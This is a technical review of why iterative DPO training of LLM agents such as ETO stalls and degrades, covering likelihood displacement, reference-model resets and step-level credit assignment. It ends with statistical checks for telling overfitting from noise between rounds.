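Jiao and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of a fresh supply of problems. They divided about 790,000 mathematics problems into five parts and gave Llama-3.1-8B a different part in each round. For Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, they reused one set of 300,000 problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH, the set of competition problems.

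| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new problems each round | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathstral-7B, same problems each round | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | – | – |

Accuracy rose in all five rounds with new problems, but with the same problems it rose twice and then fell by 0.4 points. That drop is smaller than the standard error on a test of 5,000 problems, which is about 0.7 points. The two rows also differ in both the model and the problems. Jiao and colleagues couldn't give Mathstral the larger collection as new material, because its developers had already trained it on those problems. So the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

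They give a second reason for plateaus. In most rounds, they judged answers by majority vote among the model's own outputs, and the quality of those judgements eventually stopped improving. This reason doesn't apply to ETO, which takes its rewards from the environment.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Binary rewards probably make the shortage worse. This is an inference from the published set-ups, and Song and colleagues did not test it.

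When a WebShop agent scores higher than an imperfect expert, its attempt becomes the chosen side of a pair, which gives the round a chosen side the agent had never trained on. In ALFWorld no attempt can beat a successful expert, so the chosen sides never change. The agent may find a new or shorter way to finish a chore, but ETO cannot train on it.

Even in WebShop the gain is temporary. ETO compares each round's attempts with the original expert set, so a purchase that beats the expert doesn't replace the stored expert trajectory. The agent has to beat the expert again in the next round to produce another success.

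The agents' inability to beat the expert probably doesn't fully explain the early decline on ALFWorld. ScienceWorld's experts come from search programs and presumably earn full marks, so agents can't beat them either, yet ETO improved there for two rounds. For IPR, Xiong and colleagues kept only the expert trajectories that they counted as correct. If that means a full score, IPR's agents couldn't beat the experts on WebShop, yet they improved for four rounds. But IPR also learned from comparisons of single steps, so its result doesn't establish what happens in ETO.

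### Answers that grow more alike

More attempts per task would help only if the attempts differed. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) measured how varied a model's answers remain over repeated training. It did not test agents, only reasoning tasks in which the model writes a single answer: commonsense questions, GSM8K, MATH and short Python programs.

The first round fine-tuned each model on correct solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75, and Wu and colleagues sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They compared three ways of using the results over five rounds in all:

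- Repeated imitation trains the model on its own correct answers.
- Iterative DPO trains it on pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers.
- The mixed method alternates between the two.

Both sides of a pair came from the latest model, so the supply of pairs was much richer than ETO's. Accuracy generally rose under all three methods, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The preprint version, *Progress or Regress?* (2024), lists each method's best accuracy, shown here for GSM8K in per cent.

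| Model | Share of first-round samples correct | After round 1 | Best with repeated imitation | Best with iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.8 | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 |

Iterative DPO did better than imitation for the two models that were already right more than half the time, and worse for the one that wasn't. The same pattern holds for all twelve combinations of model and task in the study, although one of the differences is only 0.1 points. It may arise because a weaker model fails to produce any correct answer for more of the problems, and those problems can't supply pairs. Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as preliminary.

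Wu and colleagues then collected the test problems that Mistral-7B solved after later rounds but not after the first. When they let the first-round model try these problems up to 64 times, it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mainly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. The commonsense results are weak evidence for this, because each question has five options and blind guessing would almost certainly hit the right one in 64 tries. The mathematics results are stronger evidence. If the conclusion is right, repeated rounds do little to help the model solve the hardest problems, and its own answers to them still cannot supply a pair.

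Wu and colleagues found that as accuracy rose over the rounds, the 50 answers to each problem became less varied under all three training methods. They measured variety by the share of distinct word sequences, by how far the answers differed in meaning, and, for GSM8K, by the share of distinct equations, and all three measures fell. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than repeated imitation. Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied, and the decline among incorrect ones matters most for the supply of pairs. If agents behave in the same way, their rejected attempts also grow more alike, and each extra attempt adds less.

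Performance on unfamiliar problems gave a more mixed picture. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell under repeated imitation and the mixed method but rose under iterative DPO. To see who gained, they calculated

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

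The disparity grew under all three methods. Wu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO improved on the easier problems at the expense of the harder ones, but the disparity can grow without any loss on the hard problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and stayed at 10% on level 5, the disparity would grow from 0.75 to 0.80. The safer reading is that iterative DPO disproportionately improved accuracy on easy problems.

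Model size may also matter. Wu and colleagues repeated the mixed method with Llama-2-70B on GSM8K. The model's answers became less varied, as with the smaller models, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar MATH problems improved. They did not run iterative DPO alone at this size.

DPO does not always reduce variety, either. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) compared Flan-T5-Large, a small older model, before and after its first DPO step on mathematics problems. The step hardly changed single-answer accuracy but clearly raised the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was correct. The model also produced more usable solutions for the next round of training. This result covers only one step, so it is compatible with the decline Wu and colleagues found over several rounds.

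## How training on the pairs starts to harm the agent

Scores probably fall because of what DPO does with pairs the agent has already learned, and because it compares whole trajectories when only a step or two went wrong. A shortage of useful pairs can explain why the loop stops helping, but not why scores fall, since an agent with nothing left to learn from its pairs could stay as good as it was.

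The DPO loss has the same form for agents and chat models, so its mathematics applies to both. Measurements are less certain to apply to agents, because most come from models that write a single answer. The relevant agent results compare whole methods that differ in several ways at once.

### Preferences without exceptions

A pair in ETO records one comparison with one winner. With *m* for the margin, its loss is

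$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(\beta m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right)$$

For every value of beta, the loss on a pair falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Training therefore keeps pushing to widen the margin, however wide it already is.

Beta does set a stopping point when results are mixed. If people compared the same two chat answers many times and preferred the first in 80% of cases, the average loss would be lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, which gives

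$$m = \frac{\log 4}{\beta}$$

Training would settle at a margin of about 14 with beta at 0.1, and about 3 with beta at 0.5. If the first answer won every time, the sigmoid would have to equal 1, which is impossible at any finite margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent a certain win only as an infinite difference in reward. The ideal model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. They checked this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. Over 18,000 updates, DPO converged on always giving A, at every value of beta they tried. The toy model had only three adjustable numbers, so the experiment shows where the loss leads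 if nothing stops it, but not how far a real training run gets.

In their view, ordinary RLHF has some accidental protection against overfitting because it trains a separate reward model, which in practice underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit preferences that are certain. DPO skips the separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worry most about small samples, in which a preference that holds 80% of the time can look certain. In ETO the winner is rarely in doubt, since a success is better than a failure, but why it won is much less clear. The preference label covers every difference between the expert trajectory and the failure, including incidental ones such as the length of a search query or the phrasing of the thoughts that GPT-4 added. After the agent has learned the useful difference, training can keep lowering the loss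 through any of these.

In practice, the margin stops growing because training stops. A pair also affects the agent less as its margin $m$ widens, because its weight in training is $\sigma(-\beta m)$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that this weight starts at one half. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls to 0.05 at a margin of 30, then becomes about ten times smaller with every further 23 points of margin. This limits a pair's effect only while the reference model stays the same, and ETO replaces that model every round.

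### Successes that become less likely

Suppose a pair's chosen trajectory starts the round with a log-probability of −50 and its rejected trajectory starts at −55. Training lowers the chosen one by 10, to −60, and the rejected one by 40, to −95, so the margin is 30. With beta at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, close to its minimum of zero, but the agent is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely to produce the successful trajectory.

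The loss is the same for any other route to a margin of 30:

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Loss at beta 0.1 | The successful trajectory becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −25 | 0.05 | 148 times more likely |
| 0 | −30 | 0.05 | No more or less likely |
| −10 | −40 | 0.05 | 22,000 times less likely |

The 22,000-fold drop in probability may do little harm, depending on how it is spread across the trajectory's tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so many small drops can produce the same total as one large drop. If the agent's part of the successful trajectory has 200 tokens and the drop is spread evenly, each token becomes about 5% less likely, and the agent may still buy the right product in slightly different words. If the whole drop falls on one click, the agent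 will almost never make that click again.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of the chosen response "likelihood displacement". The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the training loss doesn't control which ones. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

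Training can lower the side it should favour because both sides share the same weights. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in weight space that raise each of them fastest. A small DPO step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term is the effect of raising the chosen trajectory's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected trajectory's probability. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and they point 40 degrees apart, the expression is 1 − 1.53, or −0.53, so the successful trajectory becomes less likely. The corresponding value for the rejected trajectory is 1.53 − 4, or −2.47. The margin therefore widens by 1.94 even though both trajectories become less likely.

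This happens most readily when the two responses are alike. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score with the same structure as the expression above, but using the model's internal representations of the two responses instead of gradients. In the chat datasets they examined, pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts that Pal and colleagues' earlier work on Smaug began from a similar observation, a loss of accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. A failure that comes close to success can therefore be risky to train on as well as informative.

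The rejected response's log-probability can also fall without limit, while the chosen response's can't rise above zero because a probability can't exceed one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the shape of the logarithm lets the rejected response dominate training even when the chosen probability is rising and the rejected one is falling, as intended. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected response and reports that the chosen response's probability recovers, which fits this explanation.

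#### What experiments on single answers found

Razin and colleagues showed that DPO on even a single prompt can make the preferred answer less likely. They gave a model a statement and asked whether it agreed, with a one-token answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, they ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. This was benign, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and tokens such as "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely. "Sure" and "Yes" mean nearly the same thing, so training the model against "Yes" also trained it against the meaning they share.

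The damage can also make a model less safe. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses were most similar prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response.

Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses dropped sharply. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which DPO lowers the probability of nearly every response and shifts it to the one that was already most likely. In an agent, this could strengthen its default behavior, though this is a guess based on models that give single answers.

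Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, measured what happens when training repeats the same pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using a fixed set of preferred and dispreferred summaries. They then used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries from before and after training. The table also gives results for SquaredPO, their alternative loss, which in effect raises beta for a response as its probability falls.

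| Passes over the pairs | Win rate with DPO (%) | Win rate with SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

The reported uncertainty is about one point, so the DPO decline is much larger than chance would likely explain. Both losses used the same pairs and the same number of passes, so the damage depends on the loss as well as on repetition. Pipano and colleagues also tracked each chosen summary individually. Under DPO, 99.63% of the summaries whose probability fell in the first pass became less probable in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

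After one pass, many chosen summaries had already become less likely, but the DPO model still did slightly better than before training. The harm appeared as their probability kept falling. Beta was only 0.01 in this experiment, a tenth of the lowest value in ETO, so the training pressure to separate chosen from rejected summaries faded much more slowly. The effect was therefore probably larger than it would be in ETO over the same number of passes.

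#### Whether ETO's pairs are more or less at risk

ETO clones the expert trajectories before it starts, and this may make displacement more likely. *MaPPO* recounts an argument from later work by Rafailov and colleagues. If the chosen trajectories look like random samples from the reference model, their average chosen reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Delta(e)\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right) \le 0$$

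Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far two distributions differ. Any change to the model then lowers the chosen side on average. *MaPPO*'s description of the fall as inevitable is too strong for ETO, because ETO's chosen trajectories come from tasks the agent failed, where the cloned agent has evidently not reproduced the expert well. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without this fine-tuning, so cloning can't be the only cause.

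There is an argument on the other side that applies to ETO more directly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model, which is close to ETO's arrangement. It proves that the DPO gradient is then almost the same as the gradient for imitating the chosen side, plus a term that holds the model near its reference. The reason is that pushing down a model's own random samples has no net effect on average:

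$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(e \mid u)\right] = 0$$

This follows because probabilities sum to one. ETO keeps only the attempts that lose to the expert. If those are exactly the failures, the average gradient becomes $\nabla \log P(\text{failure})$, so lowering their probability makes the agent less likely to fail. At the start of a round, ETO should therefore raise the probability of the expert's solution and lower the chance of failure, which fits the gains in the early rounds.

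The protection weakens as the round goes on because the identity requires fresh samples from the current agent, but ETO collects its attempts once and trains on them for three passes. By the last pass, the agent may rarely produce those failures any more, and training to make them even less likely can then also reduce the probability of other outputs that depend on the same weights.

There is little evidence from agents on whether a falling chosen probability harms them. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that checking whether the chosen reward was positive was a better way to pick a good version of the agent than using the margin. This links falling chosen probability to worse agents but doesn't show that one causes the other.

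### What resetting the reference model does

A pair that reaches a margin of 30 ends the round with a weight of about 0.05. The reset at the start of the next round returns the weight to 0.5. If the agent then fails the task in nearly the same way, DPO trains on the same contrast again with about ten times the weight it had at the end of the previous round.

The table follows such a pair, assuming that each round widens its margin by 30 and that beta is 0.1.

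| | Start of round 1 | Start of round 2 | Start of round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total margin since cloning | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Weight if the cloned agent stays the reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Weight if the reference resets each round | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the cloned agent as a permanent reference, the pair would hardly affect the later rounds.

The reset also hides that the successful trajectories are gradually becoming less likely. If the chosen reward falls by 10 in each of three rounds, it is −10 at the end of every round because it restarts from zero each time. Measured against the cloned agent, it is −30, and the successful trajectory has become about ten trillion times less likely.

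#### The ideal case

An exact calculation shows how much force the resets can add. In DPO's ideal solution, one round multiplies each trajectory's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to rescaling, and the next round does the same again from there. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, work through the steps, which for an unchanging reward give

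$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_K \propto \pi_0\, e^{Kr/\beta} = \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/K}\right)$$

Here $\propto$ means "proportional to", $\pi_0$ is the cloned agent, and $\pi_K$ is the agent after *K* rounds. The last expression is the ideal solution for a single round with beta divided by *K*. Three rounds at a beta of 0.5 therefore restrain the agent only as much as one round at 0.17.

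For a task that the agent either completes or fails, *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that each exact round multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. Song and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for ALFWorld, which gives a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Exact rounds at beta 0.5 | Equivalent beta for a single round | Odds of success, starting from even |
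|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 55 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 403 to 1 |

These figures depend on strong assumptions:

- Every round reaches the exact optimum over all possible trajectories, including those that appear in no pair.
- The reward is the same in every round and matches real success.
- The model can represent any set of probabilities.
- The agent starts with some chance of success. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that repeated rounds can't help with a task where that chance is zero, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

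Real training falls far short of this ideal. ETO's first round on ALFWorld multiplied the odds of success on seen test tasks by about 1.5, compared with the ideal factor of 7.4. So the calculation describes which way resets push the agent and how their effect accumulates, but not how large that effect is.

#### When the extra force does harm

Under these assumptions, resetting the reference model helps. The chance of success approaches one, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that exact rounds of iterative DPO keep moving the model closer to the best possible model. Li and colleagues reset the reference model because, they argue, a fixed reference can let margins on later, harder pairs grow so large that the model stops learning from those pairs.

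Training starts to harm the agent when the pairs imply a reward that differs from the real one. Suppose the successes happen to share a harmless habit, such as opening the first search result, and training treats the habit as worth 0.2 in reward. With beta at 0.5, one exact round would multiply the odds of the habit by 1.5, and three rounds would multiply them by 3.3. Reusing the same pairs adds the same error each round, whereas fresh pairs might show that the habit is irrelevant, because some successes would lack it.

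*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which trains agents on mathematics problems over several turns, describes the choice of reference model as one between limiting the agent's total change from its starting point and limiting its change in each round. Keeping the initial model as the reference limits the total. Updating the reference limits each round's change but lets the total grow without limit. Fu and Xue's merged reference models, which blend in earlier versions, are a compromise.

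Resets alone don't cause a decline. Li and colleagues trained vision-language models in three stages, resetting the reference and moving to new, harder pairs each time. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share of image descriptions with invented objects fell from 56% to 29%, then 26%, then 21%. These models aren't agents, but Choudhury's household agent also improved through three rounds with resets and new responses. The most likely cause of the decline is the combination of resets and repeated pairs. ETO always has both, so we can't tell from its results how much of the decline comes from the resets. Running its later rounds with the cloned agent as a permanent reference would test this directly.

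### Good steps inside a failed attempt

A trajectory's probability is a product over its steps, so its log-probability is a sum, and so is the change for the rejected side:

$$\Delta(e_l) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

Here $h_j$ is everything before step *j*, including the task instruction. DPO multiplies the gradient of every term in this sum by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. This factor depends on the whole pair, so it doesn't show which step was wrong. This is a form of the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions led to a result.

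In the earlier example, the rejected trajectory's log-probability fell by 40. If that drop was spread evenly over ten steps, each step's log-probability fell by 4, making the agent about 55 times less likely to take that step in the same situation. Nine of the ten steps might have been correct. Lowering only the mistaken step's log-probability by 40 would have produced the same loss and left the other nine unchanged, but the loss does not favour that outcome.

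When two trajectories start with identical steps, those steps add the same amount to both sides and cancel out of the margin, so the loss acts only from the point where the trajectories diverge. The two hair-treatment purchases, for example, began with the same search and the same product page, and these steps would cancel if the accompanying thoughts were also identical. But ETO usually takes its chosen trajectory from an expert whose thoughts are worded differently. After the first different word, the two histories no longer match, so even an identical click doesn't cancel exactly.

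With a large sample of fresh, random attempts, the errors in whole-trajectory pairs average out. Training against the failures lowers the chance of failing, and steps unrelated to failure should end up about as likely as before. ETO, however, takes one attempt per task and reuses it for three passes, so if a correct step appears in an attempt that fails by chance, few other attempts offset the training against it. If the agent attempts its tasks at a temperature of zero, this averaging doesn't apply, because the attempts are no longer random samples.

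The problem probably gets worse as the agent improves. Early in training, a failed attempt may be wrong at almost every step, so making all of those steps less likely does little harm. As the agent gets better, its failures are more likely to contain one mistake among many good steps. That would help explain why the same loss is useful in round one and damaging in round three.

This explanation has the most direct support from experiments on agents. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* compares three training methods over successive rounds, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter agent, which searches the web and uses tools. The agents are tested on the easiest questions in GAIA, a set of research tasks with checkable answers. ETO improved the agent at first, but by round three its score had fallen below the starting agent's 46.2%. IPR, which adds comparisons of single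 steps, scored 56.4% in rounds two and three. The paper's own method, which trains only on steps where a different action turned a failure into a success, scored 61.5% in both of those rounds.

The paper attributes ETO's decline to penalising every step of a failed attempt, which makes the agent "unlearn correct behaviors". The ranking of the three methods fits that explanation, since those that targeted the mistakes more narrowly did better. ETO's decline also appears here with a newer model and on live web tasks. But the methods also build different pairs from different sources, and the test has only about 40 questions, so one standard error is close to 8 points. A better experiment would use the same pairs throughout and change only whether the loss includes the correct steps of each failed attempt.

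The paper's own method resets the reference model every round, as ETO does, and still kept its score in round three. It collects new failures each round and trains on single decisions, so training can damage fewer good steps. Resetting the reference model seems tolerable when the pairs are new and precise, which is a reason to change the pairs before changing the loss.

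## Checks to run after each round

If the score falls after a round, the agent may have overfitted, the test may be too small to distinguish a real decline from noise, or something other than the training may have changed. A few extra measurements after each round can separate these cases. Most take little extra work because the loop already produces the data, but the developer has to divide up the tasks before the first round.

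### Dividing the tasks

The loop needs three separate sets of tasks:

- Training tasks supply the attempts and the pairs.
- Selection tasks decide which round's agent to keep.
- Final test tasks measure that agent once, after the decision.

The third set is necessary because the winning round's selection score is probably a little lucky.

The selection and final sets should both contain new tasks of familiar types and some tasks of types not used in training. On ALFWorld, a developer could train on four of the six chore types, keep the fifth for selection and save the sixth for the final test. If the agent's score falls only on the unseen type, that suggests the agent has become too specialised.

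*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) similarly divides a benchmark for finding which agent and which step caused a failure. It uses 3,400 cases for training, another 200 for validation while the system develops, and separate datasets for testing outside the training distribution.

### What to record

| Reading | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Number of pairs | Count the pairs left after discarding ties |
| Repeated tasks | Share of this round's pairs whose task also produced a pair last round |
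| Distance between failures | Average difference between failed attempts, both within the round and from last round's failure at the same task |
| Chosen reward | Average change in the successes' log-probability, since the round began and since cloning |
| Margin | Chosen reward minus the same change for the failures |
| Trajectory length | Turns and tokens per attempt, and the share of attempts that hit the step limit |
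| Scores | Average reward on training and selection tasks, separately for each task type |

The training score requires no extra runs, because every round starts with an attempt at each training task. These attempts use the agent from the previous round, so an agent's score isn't available until the next round.

A simple distance between two failures compares the sets of tools they used. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), which is about agent benchmarks with changing environments, uses the Jaccard distance:

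$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets, and the fraction is the number of tools in both divided by the number in either. If the agent searches, opens a product and buys it in one failed attempt, and does the same but also selects an option in another, the attempts share three of four kinds of action and the distance is 0.25. WebShop has so few kinds of action that comparing the sets of products opened would be more informative. The measure ignores the order of actions, so it can miss real differences.

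Embeddings can capture more by turning text into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) embedded diagnoses of failed trajectories from early, middle and late in training. On WebShop, the failures formed compact clusters that moved far during training. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, they were more spread out and overlapped between phases because some errors kept recurring. The agents in that study learned from fresh attempts throughout, so ETO's failures might change less. The paper shows the clusters in a flattened plot, which distorts distances, so a developer should calculate the distances from the embeddings themselves.

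TRL, a widely used training library, multiplies the chosen reward and margin by beta before logging them, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. Runs with different betas are comparable only after dividing the logged values by beta, which gives the change in log-probability.

### Which readings track a failing agent

Jiaqiang Tang's *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (June 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B on tau2-bench, a set of 375 customer-service tasks in the airline, retail, telecom and banking domains. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up or change records.

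Tang first added ToolGraph, a control layer built partly from the agent's earlier successes. It puts advice on the order of tool calls into the prompt and ranks the agent's candidate calls. This raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338.

Tang made 161 preference pairs from the agent's own successes and failures. Each pair contrasts the actions at the point where two attempts diverged. A filter discarded candidate pairs that conflicted with the benchmark's annotations, for example because the rejected action was correct. It removed 57% of the candidates in retail and 12% to 26% in the other domains, so an attempt's final result is evidently a poor label for a single action within it.

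Tang then trained with DPO in 16 configurations that varied beta, the learning rate and the number of updates. The best one raised the average reward to 0.355. Most of the gain came from airline, which rose from 0.667 to 0.713, and retail, which rose from 0.289 to 0.319. The table compares the best run, which Tang deployed, with two that went wrong. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen side's log-probability changed more favourably than the rejected side's.

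| Run | Beta | Learning rate | Updates | Chosen reward | Margin | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Overfitted | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Catastrophic | 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

Only chosen reward ranks the three agents correctly. In the overfitted run, the banking reward fell to 0.01, and in the catastrophic run, the agent lost abilities in airline and retail. Yet the catastrophic run has the largest margin and the highest preference accuracy, so a developer who relied on either measure would have deployed the worst of the three agents.

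The deployed and overfitted runs differ only in the number of updates, so comparing them isolates the effect of more training on the same pairs. If training used one processor, each update covered eight pairs, so 100 updates made about five passes over the data and 150 made about seven and a half. The catastrophic run also changed beta and the learning rate, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

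The banking collapse amounts to only about six tasks out of 97, because the deployed agent's reward there was already just 0.072. A drop of that size would lower the average over all 375 tasks by only 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is why the scores need to be separated by task type.

The units of Tang's figures are also uncertain, because Tang's formula for chosen reward leaves out beta, while TRL's logs include it. In the catastrophic run, the correct actions became over 2,000 times less likely if the table shows logged values, and about three times less likely if it doesn't. The chosen reward is negative in both cases, and Tang's advice depends on its sign.

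The study is a limited guide to repeated training because each of its 16 configurations was a single stage of DPO, so it can't show whether performance declines over several rounds. The preference pairs, the choice of run and the evaluation all used the same tasks, so the results can't show how an overfitted agent does on new ones. Tang also had only one baseline run and reports no error ranges.

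Results from chat models show that a negative chosen reward can be harmless. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed the DPO loss to require a larger margin when the reference model already preferred the chosen answer. Performance improved even though the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. Adding a term for imitating the chosen answer largely stopped that fall and improved performance for a given answer length. A negative chosen reward is therefore a reason to look closely at the selection scores, but is not enough on its own to justify stopping training.

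### Telling overfitting from noise

Suppose the selection score falls by 3 points after a round. The best way to judge the fall is to compare the two agents task by task. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, McNemar's test ignores the tasks with the same outcome both times and compares the number lost with the number gained:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{\text{lost}} - n_{\text{gained}})^2}{n_{\text{lost}} + n_{\text{gained}}}$$

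Take the number of tasks that improved minus the number that got worse, square it, and divide by the total number of tasks that changed. If training made no real difference, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Compared with ToolGraph alone, Tang's deployed agent had a higher average reward on 40 airline and retail tasks and a lower one on 25, which gives (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46, just short of the threshold. So the gain could be chance, even in the two domains where DPO helped most. Tang had also picked the best of 16 runs, which makes a chance gain more likely.

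The number of tasks needed depends on how many change outcome. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for statistical software, gives a formula from Connor (1987) that works here with a small approximation:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{c} + 0.84\sqrt{c - d^2}}{d}\right)^2$$

Here *c* is the share of tasks that change outcome in either direction, and *d* is the real fall in the success rate. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real fall, at 80%. If 10% of tasks change outcome and the success rate falls by 3 points, the agent now fails 6.5% of the tasks after passing them before, and passes 3.5% after failing them before. Detecting a fall of this size takes about 870 tasks.

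| Real fall | Tasks needed if 10% change outcome | Tasks needed if 25% change outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 310 | 780 |
| 10 points | 80 | 190 |

The usual 200-task tests can therefore detect a fall of about 6 to 10 points, but they'll usually miss one of 3.

The 10% figure is optimistic for agents that attempt each task once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' results on a task is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the success rate. At a success rate of 50%, about a quarter of tasks have different outcomes for the two models, and many of those differences come from randomness in the attempts.

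Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the randomness in an agent's scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An unchanged agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. The agent went on to search different places in each run, and only one run solved the task. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account for randomness between runs, but not for the choice of tasks.

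#### More attempts or more tasks

Repeated attempts help when tasks are scarce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of noise. With *K* attempts per task by each agent, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the real change in success rate varies from task to task. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much each agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. Running more attempts per task reduces only the contribution of the $\sigma^2$ terms.

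For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, Wang found that the standard error from repeated attempts was about six times the one from the choice of tasks. If successive rounds of an agent behave the same way and 25% of single outcomes differ, detecting a 3-point fall takes the following:

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total attempts by each agent |
|---|---|---|
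| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 5 | 480 | 2,400 |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 |

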